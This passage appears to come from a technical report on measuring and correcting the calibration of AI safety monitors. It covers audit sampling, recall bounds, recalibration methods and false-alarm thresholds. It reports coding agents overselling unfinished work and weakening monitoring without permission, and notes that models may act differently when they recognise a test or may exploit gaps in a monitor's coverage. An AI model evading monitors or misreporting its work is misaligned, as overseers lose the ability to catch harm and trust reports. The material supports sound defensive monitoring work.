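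More importantly, a monitor could achieve this kind of calibration without reading anything the monitored model wrote, because the strategy above uses only past forecasts and outcomes. Foster and Hart (2023) give the example of a place where it rains every other day. One forecaster alternates between 100% and 0%, and another always says 50%. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second is as useless as the monitor that gave every output the same score. The Brier score distinguishes them, with 0 for the first and 0.25 for the second.

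In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart therefore recommend testing forecasters by their Brier score, since anyone can achieve a good calibration score. *Predictions as statements and decisions* describes a stronger standard, which requires forecasts to match frequencies for each combination of score and situation. That standard would have exposed the monitor that overstated the odds in only one of two streams. But a monitor could meet it for a few chosen kinds of output and be unable to tell harmful outputs from harmless ones within each kind.

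The forecaster in these games also learns the outcome of every round, but the company learns whether an output was harmful only if someone audits it, and it audits just 100 of its 10,000 outputs a day. If it audits only the highest-scoring ones, it gets no feedback on the low scores, and a model that responded to the monitor could make those scores badly wrong without any error appearing in the company's records.

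## How can calibration be estimated when few outputs are ever checked?

A company that audits only flagged outputs learns its monitor's precision but not its miss rate. At a threshold of 0.10, the graded monitor flags 100 outputs a day and auditors find that 12 are harmful, so precision is 12%. The auditors never see the eight harmful outputs among the other 9,900. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision to flag an output also determines whether anyone checks whether it is harmful.

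Checking a few unflagged outputs helps only if the company corrects for the sampling rate. Suppose it also audits a random 1% of unflagged outputs, or 99 a day, and finds 0.08 harmful ones a day on average. If it calculates recall from the audited outputs alone, it gets 12 / 12.08, or 99%, but the true recall is 60%. It also gets a false positive rate of 47% instead of 0.9%, because flagged outputs make up so much of the audited set.

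Medical researchers call this error verification bias. Patients with a positive test are more likely to get the biopsy or scan that confirms or rules out the disease, so a study of only verified patients overstates how well the test finds disease. *Assessment of Diagnostic Tests When Disease Verification Is Subject to Selection Bias* (Begg and Greenes, 1983) corrects for this by estimating the disease rate for each test result from the verified patients, then applying those rates to everyone who took the test. For the company, the same correction scales 0.08 harmful outputs in 99 to 8 in 9,900, so recall is 12 / 20, or 60%.

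The correction assumes that, among patients with the same test result and recorded characteristics, the choice of whom to verify is unrelated to who is ill. An engineer who picks unflagged outputs to check because they look odd would violate this assumption. Picking them at random avoids the problem.

### Weighting each audit

The same idea works when every output has its own chance of an audit. Let pᵢ be that chance for output i, and let yᵢ be 1 if the output is harmful and 0 if not. The estimated rate of harm at a given score is

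Σ (yᵢ / pᵢ) / Σ (1 / pᵢ),

where both sums cover only the audited outputs with that score. This is inverse-probability weighting. An output with a 1 in 80 chance of an audit counts 80 times, once for itself and 79 times for similar outputs that nobody checked. The company has to record every pᵢ, and none can be zero.

The table applies this to the graded monitor over 100 days, with 10,000 audits in total. As in the earlier example, the outputs scored 0.01 include some risky changes to login code, and the company audits those more often than the rest.

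| Score | Outputs | Chance of an audit | Audits | Harmful outputs found | Estimated total | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 | 800 | 800 | 800 |
| 0.10 | 8,000 | 1/2 | 4,000 | 200 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01, login code | 10,000 | 1/5 | 2,000 | 80 | 400 | 400 |
| 0.01, other | 80,000 | 1/80 | 1,000 | 1 | 80 | 100 |
| 0.001 | 900,000 | 1/900 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 300 |

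At a score of 0.01, auditors found 81 harmful outputs in 3,000 checks. Without weights, that is a rate of 2.7%, and the company would conclude that the score is much too low. With weights, the estimate is 480 in 90,000, or 0.53%. This is close to the true rate of 0.56%, so the score is almost twice as high as it should be.

The plan in the last row fails to give a useful estimate. With 300 harmful outputs among 900,000, a sample of 1,000 contains none about 72% of the time, which gives an estimate of zero. Finding one would give an estimate of 900. The estimate is right on average, but no single sample can give one near 300. The plan also catches about 120 fewer harmful outputs than using all the audits on flagged outputs would.

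### What an empty sample rules out

Suppose the company checks 300 of a day's 9,900 unflagged outputs at random and finds nothing harmful. If m of the unflagged outputs are harmful, the chance that the check misses them all is about (1 − 300/9,900)^m. This is 78% when m is eight, and it drops below 5% only when m is close to 100. At 95% confidence, the company therefore can't rule out that the monitor missed nearly 100 harmful outputs. Since the company has caught 12, it can conclude only that recall is at least 11%.

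Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation*, give the number of checks needed for a stronger conclusion. Their work covers any filter that decides which items get a closer look, such as a search for relevant documents in a lawsuit. If N₀ is the number of unflagged outputs and δ the acceptable chance of error, an empty random sample rules out m or more misses when its size is at least

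N₀ × (1 − δ^(1/m)).

Ruling out six or more misses among 9,900 outputs at 95% confidence takes about 3,900 checks, or 39 days' worth of audits for one day's outputs. The graded monitor, which misses eight, would correctly fail this test about 98% of the time.

Sampling over a longer period requires far fewer checks per day, because the required sample size depends mainly on the share of misses to be ruled out and barely on the size of the pool. Over 100 days, the company would have 990,000 unflagged outputs, and ruling out an average of six or more misses a day would take about 4,900 checks, or 49 a day. But the average over 100 days can be low even if one week had many misses, and the company would have to wait until the end of the period for the result.

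Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari prove that the company can't avoid these checks by studying its flagged outputs more carefully. Two situations can have identical flagged outputs even if every unflagged output is harmful in one of them. A procedure that uses labels only from flagged outputs receives the same data in both, so it must give the same upper limit on misses. To be valid in the harmful situation, that limit has to allow for every unflagged output being harmful. Adding more labels from flagged outputs, or unlimited unlabelled data, doesn't change this.

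They also prove a lower bound on the number of unflagged outputs that any valid procedure must check. Let δ be the highest acceptable chance of ruling out m or more misses when they exist, and β the highest acceptable chance of failing to rule them out when there are no misses at all. When there are none, the expected number of checks is at least

(1 − β − δ) × N₀ / m.

The proof assumes that m harmful outputs are placed at random among the N₀ unflagged ones. A procedure that checks T of them has at most an mT/N₀ chance of finding a harmful one, and if it finds none, it behaves exactly as it would if all were harmless. With both error rates at 5%, the company needs at least 1,485 checks. The simple random sample needs about 2.6 times as many, so a better search could reduce the number of checks by at most about 60%, even if it chose each output based on all the earlier results.

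This is a worst-case result. A company that assumed harm is rarer at lower scores could conclude more from fewer checks, but that assumption is part of what it wants to test. The guarantee also requires correct labels and a threshold fixed before the audit, so the company can't use the same labels to repair its scores and to certify the repaired monitor.

When harmful outputs are rare, a small number of misses can still mean low recall. If an audit establishes that missed harmful outputs make up less than 0.1% of all outputs, and 0.2% of all outputs are harmful, this guarantees only that recall is above 50%.

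### Using scores to choose what to check

Using the monitor's scores to choose which outputs to check can make random sampling much more efficient, though without a worst-case guarantee. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views going to content that breaks its rules. Each day, Pinterest draws a random sample in which an item's chance of selection rises with its views and its risk score from the company's safety models. A language model labels the sample, and Pinterest weights each label by one over the item's chance of selection to produce the estimate.

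For a company that counts every output equally, the views drop out of the formula, and the chance of selection is proportional to

s^γ + ε,

where s is the suspicion score, γ sets how strongly the sample favours high scores, and ε is a small constant that gives every output some chance. With γ = 0, all outputs have the same chance.

The score affects which outputs people check but is never used as a label, so a miscalibrated score makes the estimate less precise without biasing it. Dobi and colleagues tested this in a simulation by making the risk scores worse at separating violations from other content. The estimates stayed within 0.3% of the truth on average, but their confidence intervals widened by 27% under moderate deterioration and 63% under severe. A company can therefore use a miscalibrated score to help choose which outputs to check when measuring that score's calibration.

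The number of audits needed depends heavily on the choice of γ. The table gives the number needed to estimate the graded monitor's 20 harmful outputs a day with a standard error of 5, ignoring ε and allowing the same output to be drawn more than once.

| Chance of an audit proportional to | Audits at the lowest score | Audits that find harm | Audits needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| nothing (equal chances) | 90% | 0.2% | 8,000 |
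| square root of the score | 68% | 2.2% | 2,800 |
| score | 21% | 16% | 5,900 |
| square of the score | 0.07% | 38% | 1.7 million |

Sampling by squared score finds the most harm per audit but gives by far the worst estimate. Three of the 20 harmful outputs have the lowest score, so this plan almost never samples them, and when it does sample one, that output gets an enormous weight in the estimate. The ideal chance of selection is proportional to the square root of the true risk, which is why the plan in the second row gives such a good estimate.

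Dobi and colleagues saw a similar pattern in simulated data with 0.5% violations and 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 narrowed the confidence interval by about 46%. At γ = 4, violations made up a fifth of the sample, but the interval was 2.9 times as wide as at γ = 1. In production, sampling by views and score together found 6 to 11 times as many violations as sampling by views alone, but the simulation shows that finding more violations doesn't guarantee a better estimate.

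### When the labels are wrong

Sampling formulas assume that a check gives the right answer. If a labeller recognises a share r of harmful outputs and wrongly condemns a share f of harmless ones, then at a true base rate of θ the measured rate is

rθ + f(1 − θ).

When harm is rare, the error in the measured rate comes mostly from the labeller's false positive rate, f. In an example from Dobi and colleagues, the true rate is 0.1% and the labeller has a true positive rate, r, of 90% and an f of 0.1%. The measured rate is then 90% too high.

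The Rogan–Gladen correction reverses the formula:

θ = (measured rate − f) / (r − f).

This correction removes the bias if the company knows r and f. But estimating an f of 0.1% with a standard error of 0.02 percentage points takes about 25,000 outputs known to be harmless. Pinterest normally publishes the uncorrected rate and monitors the error rates separately. Dobi and colleagues suggest applying the correction once f reaches about a tenth of the measured rate.

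Auditing errors distort the estimate most when they carry large weights. In the 100-day table, each audited output at the lowest score represents 900 outputs. An auditor who wrongly labelled one harmless output in 1,000 as harmful would produce about one false find there, raising the estimate for that row by 900, three times the true number of harmful outputs. Getting a second opinion on every harmful verdict at a low score would take little work because there are so few. Pinterest does something similar after a sudden rise in its estimate, rerunning the labelling and sending the most influential violations to experts.

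Human reviewers make mistakes too. Dobi and colleagues scored labellers against expert verdicts in two policy areas, using F1, which combines precision and recall. A majority vote of three language models scored 1.8 and 0.6 points below a single trained reviewer, while a majority vote of three people scored 3.4 and 2.7 points above one. If errors are more common on some kinds of content, a test set chosen for convenience will also give the wrong r and f. Pinterest therefore sends human reviewers a random subsample drawn in the same way as the main sample.

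### Correcting machine labels with a few human ones

Pinterest's language model labels only a sample, but a monitor scores every output. Prediction-powered estimation uses all of those machine labels and a small number of human ones. In its simplest form, the estimate is

average machine label on unchecked outputs + average of (human label − machine label) on checked outputs.

The monitor in the first example flags 116 of 10,000 outputs, including 16 of the 20 harmful ones, so its average label is 1.16%. If people check a random sample, they find on average that the labels are too high by 0.96 percentage points, and subtracting this gives the correct rate of harmful outputs, 0.20%. Even very inaccurate labels don't bias the result, because their errors affect the average label and the correction equally on average, and so cancel in the subtraction.

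The monitor's labels can still make the estimate noisier. This monitor's 100 false alarms a day add so much variation that the company would need about five times as many human labels as it would without the monitor. The company can fix this by multiplying every machine label in both terms by a factor η between 0 and 1. With the best factor, about 0.14, it needs 11% fewer human labels than it would without the monitor.

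That saving is the most the method can achieve with this monitor. When there are many unchecked outputs, the largest possible saving equals the squared correlation between the human and machine labels. For the graded monitor with recalibrated scores, the squared correlation is the resolution divided by the uncertainty from the Brier score decomposition, 3.39 / 19.96, or 17%.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it evaluates, no method of correcting the judge's bias can reduce the number of human labels needed by more than half. The basic result applies to estimating a model's average accuracy when answers are either right or wrong, the judge gives yes-or-no verdicts, and humans label a random sample. In their experiments, the number of labels needed fell by less than half.

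When only 20 in 10,000 outputs are harmful, this limit applies to almost any monitor, even one more capable than the model it checks. If "right" means harmless, the monitored model is right 99.8% of the time, so the limit applies unless the monitor makes fewer than 20 mistakes in 10,000 verdicts. A monitor that caught all 20 harmful outputs but raised 20 false alarms would save slightly less than half of the labels.

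The limit doesn't apply to sampling by score, because outputs don't all have an equal chance of being labeled by a person. For the graded monitor, choosing outputs by the square root of their score cuts audits by about 65%, compared with 17% for prediction-powered estimation. When harm is rare, scores are more useful for choosing which outputs people check than for replacing those checks.

### Watching for a harmful shift

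A company also needs to know when an old estimate is no longer true. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of estimate to trigger an alarm. The company chooses a loss between 0 and 1, such as the squared difference between a suspicion score and the outcome. It calculates an upper confidence bound on the average loss before deployment and, at each later step, a lower confidence bound on the average loss since deployment. The alarm goes off if the lower bound exceeds the upper bound by more than a chosen tolerance.

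The bounds hold at all times simultaneously, so the company can check them every day without increasing the risk of a false alarm. If the true average loss never exceeds the tolerance, the chance that the alarm ever goes off stays below a limit set in advance, such as 5%. This holds however poor the machine labels are, as long as people also label some randomly chosen outputs at every step and the factor η depends only on earlier data. Some other methods need no human labels after deployment, but they can guarantee a low rate of false alarms only by making assumptions about the deployed model's calibration, so a company can't rely on them to test its monitor's calibration.

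Zhang and colleagues report earlier and more accurate detection than existing methods in tests on image classification, language models and telecommunications. Their guarantee limits false alarms, but not how long it takes to detect a real change. The alarm can be slow because it uses an average over the whole period since deployment. Suppose a loss averages 0.2% for 100 days and then doubles to 0.4%. Even with perfect data, the average would not exceed 0.3% until after day 200. Restarting the average every month would speed up detection, but each restart would add another chance of a false alarm.

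### Planted cases

A company can estimate recall much more easily by planting harmful outputs of its own among the real ones, because it already knows which of these are harmful. Airport security software does something similar when it projects images of weapons onto X-rays of passengers' bags. If the monitor flags 60 of 100 planted outputs, its estimated recall on them is 60%, with a standard error of 5 percentage points. The company has to write the planted outputs, but nobody needs to search through thousands of harmless ones. It can also test its auditors this way.

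The planted cases may be easier to recognise than real ones. Suppose the graded monitor flags 90% of the planted outputs but only 60% of real harmful ones. Auditors confirm 12 real harmful outputs a day, so the company estimates the total as 12 / 0.9, or 13.3, and concludes that it misses about one a day. It actually misses eight, because the true total is 12 / 0.6, or 20.

Planting variants of real harmful outputs seems more realistic, but the harmful outputs the company knows about are mostly ones its monitor flagged, and variants of those will probably be easy to catch too. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari show how to bound the share of harmful items that escape a filter after specified kinds of changes, but the bound covers only those changes. A poor result on planted cases is therefore more informative than a good one, because it reveals a weakness that may also exist in real use.

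Planted cases also can't establish calibration on their own, because the company decides how many there are. They show how scores are distributed among harmful outputs of a certain kind. To turn a score into a probability, the company still needs the base rate of harmful outputs, which it has to estimate from real outputs.

If the monitored model has to produce the test cases itself, it may behave differently when it recognises a test. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) discusses both this problem and external validity, meaning whether test results carry over to real use. OpenAI combines fixed tests, adversarial audits, and monitoring during training and deployment.

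### Monitoring inside OpenAI

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's internal monitoring system, which has four automated layers and a human response.

| Layer | Method |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | probes on the model's internal activations |
| 1 | a model that reviews activity |
| 2 | an agent that investigates |
| 3 | automated investigation |

Adding layers creates more places where selective labels can arise. Suppose a system passes activity to the next layer only if the previous one finds it suspicious, and each of four layers catches 90% of the harmful activity that reaches it. Together they catch 66%. Checking what the last layer dismissed as not suspicious would reveal only the harmful activity missed at that layer, and most of the misses happen earlier.

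Sending a random sample of all activity directly to human reviewers is a better way to measure the total loss than random checks at each layer. If every layer forwarded a random 1% of what it would otherwise have cleared, an output that looked harmless to all four layers would have a 1 in 100 million chance of reaching a person.

OpenAI evaluates its system using recorded incidents, simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the system. Recorded incidents include only cases that someone noticed, and simulated attacks have the same weakness as planted outputs. Audits of current traffic are the best way to estimate the miss rate in ordinary use, but only if they include a random sample, drawn with known probability, of activity that no layer flagged.

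### Rates in 8,600 coding sessions

Transluce's study of coding agents measured misbehaviour in real sessions instead of simulated ones, partly so that agents would not recognise a test. Zhang built one language-model judge for overselling success, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and another for weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. A case counted as severe if it was blatant and persistent, showed malicious intent, or had serious consequences, such as sending unreviewed code straight to production.

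The headline figure of about 2% for each behaviour comes from only one of the study's two collections.

| Collection | Severe monitor evasion | Severe overselling |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SWE-chat, a public dataset | 1.9% of 4,990 sessions | 1.8% of 4,788 sessions |
| Transluce's own coding sessions | 0.0% of 3,671 sessions | 0.1% of 3,627 sessions |

About 5,000 sessions are enough to measure a rate of 1.9% to within roughly 0.4 percentage points. If a behaviour occurs in 0.2% of sessions, the same number of sessions would contain only about ten cases, give or take six.

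The low rates in Transluce's own sessions also suggest that the judges have a low false positive rate. A judge with a false positive rate of 1% would have flagged about 37 of those 3,671 sessions even if none contained real monitor evasion, so the actual false positive rate there must be far lower. If it is similar for SWE-chat, most of the severe cases in that dataset are real by the judge's criteria.

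The same argument provides no information about misses, because a judge that overlooked most misbehaviour would also flag almost nothing. Zhang designed the judges especially to avoid false positives in severe cases, which tends to increase misses, so the true rates may well be higher.

The gap between the two collections shows the risk of using a base rate from someone else's data. The users, tasks and models differed, and Zhang cautions against comparing models because each ran on a different, non-random set of sessions. If a company with traffic like Transluce's calibrated its monitor to the SWE-chat figure for monitor evasion, it would overstate the odds of harm at least tenfold.

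## How can scores and thresholds be corrected, and what can correction not do?

A company can correct a miscalibrated monitor by recalibrating the scores, replacing each one with a better estimate of the probability of harm, or by keeping the scores and choosing a threshold that meets a stated limit on errors. Both methods usually need labelled outputs, weighted to correct for how the company chose which ones to check.

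### Three ways to rescale a score

Temperature scaling and Platt scaling both adjust the log-odds of a score, logit(s) = ln(s / (1 − s)). Temperature scaling divides them by a single number T:

logit(new score) = logit(s) / T.

A temperature T above 1 pulls every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a T below 1 pushes scores away from 0.5. A score of exactly 0.5 never changes, so temperature scaling can't correct scores that are all too high. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) introduced temperature scaling for neural networks in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, after finding that modern networks, unlike those of a decade earlier, were poorly calibrated.

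Platt scaling, which dates from 1999, uses two numbers:

logit(new score) = a × logit(s) + b.

Changing *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and changing *b* multiplies every output's odds by the same factor. (The base-rate correction is the case *a* = 1, with *b* calculated from the two base rates.) For both methods, the company chooses the values that give the lowest log loss on its labelled outputs.

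Isotonic regression assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It starts with the observed rate of harm at each score, from lowest to highest. Wherever the rate falls from one score to the next, it merges the two groups of outputs and assigns them their combined rate, repeating this until the rate never falls. The result is the non-decreasing curve with the smallest squared error on the labelled outputs.

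The table applies all three methods to the graded monitor, using one day's outputs and assuming that the company knows every label.

| Original score | True rate | Temperature scaling (T = 0.89) | Platt scaling (a = 0.89, b = −1.41) | Isotonic regression |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.001 | 0.03% | 0.04% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| 0.01 | 0.56% | 0.57% | 0.40% | 0.56% |
| 0.10 | 5% | 7.8% | 3.3% | 5% |
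| 0.80 | 40% | 83% | 46% | 40% |

All three repairs move the 900 outputs that used to score 0.01 below the 1% audit threshold, which saves the company $20,000 a day. However, temperature scaling makes the highest score worse, because no temperature T can move a score from above 0.5 to below it.

Isotonic regression reproduces the true rates only because every output was labelled. *Probability calibration*, a page in the documentation of the software library scikit-learn, recommends isotonic regression when there are more than about 1,000 labelled cases, and Platt scaling for small samples. But when harm is rare, the number of harmful cases matters more than the total, and a random 1,000 of the company's outputs would contain two harmful ones on average.

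The 100-day audit plan from the previous section does much better, because the auditors found 1,081 harmful outputs. With its weighted labels, isotonic regression would give new scores of 0%, 0.53%, 5% and 40%. Only the 0% score is badly wrong, because the auditors found no harmful outputs in that group. Platt scaling fits one curve to all the scores, so it would give that group a small positive probability, but its accuracy would depend on whether the curve had the right shape.

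The shape is exactly right if the log-odds of harmful and harmless outputs each follow a bell curve with the same variance, because the log of the likelihood ratio is then a straight line. According to scikit-learn's documentation, this condition often fails when one class is much rarer than the other. The documentation also recommends fitting any correction on data the classifier was not trained on, because a classifier does better on its training data, which would make the corrected probabilities too extreme.

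The error that remains after a smooth correction, such as Platt or temperature scaling, is hard to measure. Kumar, Liang and Ma (2019) found in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* that these two methods were less well calibrated than researchers had reported, and that existing techniques could not estimate the remaining error. Histogram binning, which gives every output in a bin the same new score, has a measurable error, but it needs a number of labels proportional to B/ε², where B is the number of bins and ε is the error. Ignoring constants, four bins and an error of 0.002 would require a million labels.

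A company that plans to recalibrate should care more about how well a monitor ranks outputs than about its initial calibration. Niculescu-Mizil and Caruana (2005), in *Predicting Good Probabilities with Supervised Learning*, compared many kinds of classifier before and after correction. Neural networks and bagged trees were well calibrated from the start, but boosted trees, random forests and support vector machines gave the best probabilities after correction.

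### What rescaling does to a top-100 audit

Temperature scaling keeps scores in the same order, and so does Platt scaling if its slope, a, is positive. A company that audits the 100 highest-scoring outputs will therefore audit the same 100 after either correction. If a is close to zero, Platt scaling gives outputs nearly the same score, and rounding can then create ties.

Isotonic regression creates ties by design. In an earlier example, the graded monitor gave a score of 0.90 to 100 outputs that quoted security warnings, of which only 0.2% were harmful. Isotonic regression would merge these with the 20 outputs scored 0.80 and give all 120 their combined rate of 6.8%. If the company then picks 100 of the 120 at random, it finds an average of 6.8 harmful outputs a day. If it breaks ties by the original score, it picks the same outputs as it would have without isotonic regression.

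Fitting a separate correction to each stream can also change the order of the outputs. In the two-stream example, the monitor overstated the odds tenfold in stream A, and 200 audits found 12 harmful outputs instead of 20. A single Platt correction for both streams would not change the order, so the audits would still find 12. Separate corrections would divide the odds by ten in stream A only, and the audits would again find 20.

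With too few labels, separate corrections can cause the problem they are meant to fix. Suppose the company labels 20 outputs per stream, ten from each half. There is a 28% chance that a stream's sample contains nothing harmful, and plain maximum-likelihood fitting would then give every output in that stream a score of zero. There is a 41% chance that this happens in exactly one of the two streams. In that case, all 200 audits would go to the other stream and find 12 harmful outputs.

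### Borrowing a correction from another task

Recalibration can work well on data similar to the data it was fitted on. *NEXUS* (2026) describes a safety system that estimates how risky an AI agent's plan is. Platt scaling reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of these estimates by a factor of about 6.5. The fitting and test plans came from the same synthetic benchmark, with only about 60 plans in each group. The better probabilities may have had little effect on decisions, because the system's F1 was the same with thresholds of 0.30 and 0.10 as with 0.75 and 0.70.

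In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) had language models judge how likely another model's answers were to be correct, in eight tasks that included mathematics, coding and summarising. To see how well each correction transferred between tasks, they fitted it on 24 answers from one task and tested it on 24 from another. Across 13 judges and answers from two models, this gave 1,176 combinations. The table shows the 448 combinations in the main experiment, which used eight small open-weight judges.

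| Correction | Average change in Brier score | Combinations it made worse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Temperature scaling from one other task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Platt scaling from one other task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic regression from one other task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling from the seven other tasks | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling from one other task, with an estimated base-rate correction | +0.023 | 49% |
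| Temperature scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Platt scaling with 16 labels from the new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Correcting with 16 labels from the new task worked better than using a correction borrowed from any other task. Borrowed corrections also did more harm when the judge was better to begin with. For four somewhat stronger judges, a borrowed Platt correction made 55% of combinations worse. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had the best uncorrected probabilities, the borrowed correction raised the average Brier score by 0.052. Platt scaling with 16 new labels lowered the average by the same amount and never made the score worse.

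Before correction, the average Brier score in this experiment was 0.414, much worse than the 0.25 that always answering 50% would have scored. The best correction in the table lowered the average to about 0.243, barely better than always answering 50%. Much of the gain probably came from making very overconfident judges less confident, which takes few labels.

Sixteen labels would not be enough for the company in the running example. A random sample of 16 of its outputs would contain nothing harmful 97% of the time. If all 16 also scored below 0.5, the best-fitting T would be close to zero, and temperature scaling would turn every score below 0.5 into 0 and every score above 0.5 into 1.

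Afrin and Shihab show that a correction may not carry over to a new setting even if harm is about equally common there. They construct two new tasks with the same scores and the same share of correct answers as the old one. The same correction has a calibration error of zero on one new task and 0.5 on the other. In their experiments, the difference in the share of correct answers between tasks only weakly predicted whether a borrowed Platt correction would help. The correlation was 0.25 in the main experiment, with a confidence interval that included zero, and 0.09 for answers from the second model.

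### Anchors for a new model version

A monitor's scores can also shift when its developer releases a new version. A company can check for this with anchors, a fixed set of outputs whose true status it knows. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, tested the idea with 12 language models that graded 977 Brazilian exam essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

The models' correlations with human grades were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest model's average grade was 219 points below the most lenient one's. Sunkavalli corrected each model by adding a constant, estimated from essays that people had graded.

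| Human-graded anchors | Typical error on other essays |
| --- | --- |
| none | 191 points |
| 10 | 167 points |
| 30 | 162 points |
| 100 | 160 points |

Ten anchors achieved more than three quarters of the improvement that 100 did, but most of the error remained. Adjusting the scale as well as the average reduced the error only to 154 points. A more flexible method that matched the whole distribution of grades overfitted and left an error of 178 points.

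The remaining errors had a large effect on which essays passed. With a pass mark of 600, one strict model wrongly failed 56% of all essays, judged against the human grades. Correcting its average with 100 anchors reduced this to 10% but raised the share it wrongly passed from 1% to 16%, so it still misclassified about a quarter of the essays.

New model versions caused large shifts in scores. Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same essays 133 points lower on average than Claude Sonnet 4.5, so a school that switched models would have seen scores drop sharply even if its students' writing had not got worse. Grading the same 20 essays with both versions detected four of the five version changes in the study at least 86% of the time. The smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

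This check would take little work for a monitor, because scoring old outputs again requires no new audits. But a company would need to include enough anchors near its threshold. If it drew them at random, about 90% would have the graded monitor's lowest score, and a change in how the monitor scores the most suspicious outputs would barely affect the average. Anchors also can't reveal a change in the monitored model, since they are all old outputs.

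### Errors that rescaling can't fix

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of an error that no rescaling can remove. A model states 80% confidence in every answer, and 80% of its answers are correct. The other 20% are all answers to questions where it confuses minutes with hours. The confidence is perfectly calibrated, but anyone who looked at the questions could predict every mistake.

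They split the average squared error of a rescaled score into three parts:

squared error = outcome noise + hidden information + mapping error.

Outcome noise is the uncertainty that would remain even if one used everything known about the case. Hidden information is the variation in true risk among cases with the same score, which earlier sections called grouping loss. Mapping error is the squared difference between the new score and the observed rate. Rescaling can reduce only this part. If the model in the example had stated 90% confidence, correcting this to 80% would lower the squared error from 0.17 to 0.16, and the remaining 0.16 would all be hidden information.

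Squared error is a poor guide to which problem is worth fixing. The graded monitor's squared error for the day is 19.99, which includes a mapping error of 3.42. Correcting the mapping error saves $20,000 a day. As described earlier, the 900 outputs scored 0.01 included 100 changes to login code with a true risk of 4%. Not distinguishing these changes from the rest adds hidden information of only 0.13, but separating them out would save another $15,000 a day.

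The other 16.44 counts as outcome noise only if nobody could learn more from the outputs. A reviewer who fully understood the code would know which outputs were harmful, so for that reviewer all 16.44 would be hidden information. Rescaling the same monitor's scores could not recover any of this information, though a better monitor could recover some.

Corrections that preserve the order of the scores can leave a further error, which Dey and colleagues call the pooling gap. It appears when the true rate falls as the score rises. This happened with the quoted security warnings, so isotonic regression had to give two very different groups the same score.

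The researchers also measured how much information a single score loses. They trained predictors to estimate, from four language models' internal activations and stated choices, whether the models had answered questions correctly. On yes-or-no reading questions, the predictors had a lower squared error for all four models when used directly than when used to rescale the original confidence score. On science questions, the difference was clear for only one model.

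Their own correction method needs no labels from the new setting. It trains a separate predictor on old labels, applies it to new questions, and fits an isotonic curve to its predictions instead of to true outcomes. In six tests with changed questions, this reduced squared error by 5% to 16% compared with an isotonic curve fitted to old labels. But if the predictor is 8 percentage points too high at every score, the corrected scores will be too, and adding more new questions won't fix this. That error would be forty times the base rate in the running example.

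A more accurate score can still lead to worse decisions when the correction is imperfect near the threshold. In one test, answers with a confidence of at least 0.90 were accepted and the rest were reviewed. A new correction lowered one model's highest score from 0.900015 to 0.899516, so the share of answers accepted fell from 73% to zero. Afrin and Shihab saw a similar effect at a threshold of 0.5. A Platt correction from other tasks cut the share accepted from 74% to 37% and raised the average cost of decisions by 44%. A company should therefore check how many outputs cross its threshold before it adopts a correction.

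The company should also check that the correction helps. Dey and colleagues propose a test that works like a series of bets. The company starts with a stake of 1 and, for each newly labelled case, bets part of its total that the corrected score has a smaller squared error than the old one. It adopts the correction if the total reaches 20. If the correction is no better than the old score, the bets don't gain on average, so the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%. In 47,400 replays of real comparisons, the test adopted a helpful correction 43% of the time, compared with 15% for an older test, and the researchers found no harmful adoptions.

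### A threshold that limits false alarms

A company that only wants to limit its false positive rate doesn't need probabilities. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) uses a rule that works for any score. The company scores m harmless outputs and flags future outputs that score strictly above the r-th highest of those scores.

Suppose the company wants a false positive rate of at most α. The rule can exceed this only if fewer than r of the m sample scores fall in the top α of all harmless scores. Each does so with probability α, so the chance of exceeding the limit is at most

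P(Binomial(m, α) ≤ r − 1).

The company chooses the largest r for which this is no more than δ, the acceptable chance of error. With r = 1, the formula becomes (1 − α)^m ≤ δ, so the smallest usable sample is

m ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α).

At 95% confidence, the required sample is 59 harmless outputs for a limit of 5% and 299 for a limit of 1%. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) applies the same formula to a monitor for surgery and gives 45 and 230 at 90% confidence. Each group of cases with its own guarantee needs a separate sample, so a company with ten streams and a 1% limit for each would need 2,990 harmless outputs at 95% confidence.

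This is easy when 99.8% of outputs are harmless. If the sample includes a few undetected harmful outputs, they can only raise the threshold, which reduces false alarms but increases misses.

The guarantee assumes that the sampled outputs are independent and come from the same distribution as future harmless outputs. Otherwise, false alarms can exceed the target rate, as they did in one of Gao's tests. The test used monitors that read an agent's internal activations to predict whether the agent would follow planted instructions. A threshold set on 100 harmless cases to keep false alarms to 10% flagged 14 of 75 new harmless cases, or 18.7%. If the old and new cases had come from the same distribution, the chance of at least 14 false alarms would have been about 0.2%.

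The rule also gives no information about misses. Another monitor in the same test had an AUROC of 0.92, but at the threshold for 5% false alarms it caught none of 38 harmful cases. In a different test, Gao had only 23 independent harmless cases, too few for a limit of even 10%, so the rule gave no threshold. The monitor raised no alarms in that test, which could easily be mistaken for a perfect false positive rate.

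A monitor that scores every step of a task has many chances to raise a false alarm. If each of ten steps independently has a 5% chance of triggering one, the task has a 40% chance of at least one false alarm. The solution is to treat the task as one case and set the threshold using its highest score.

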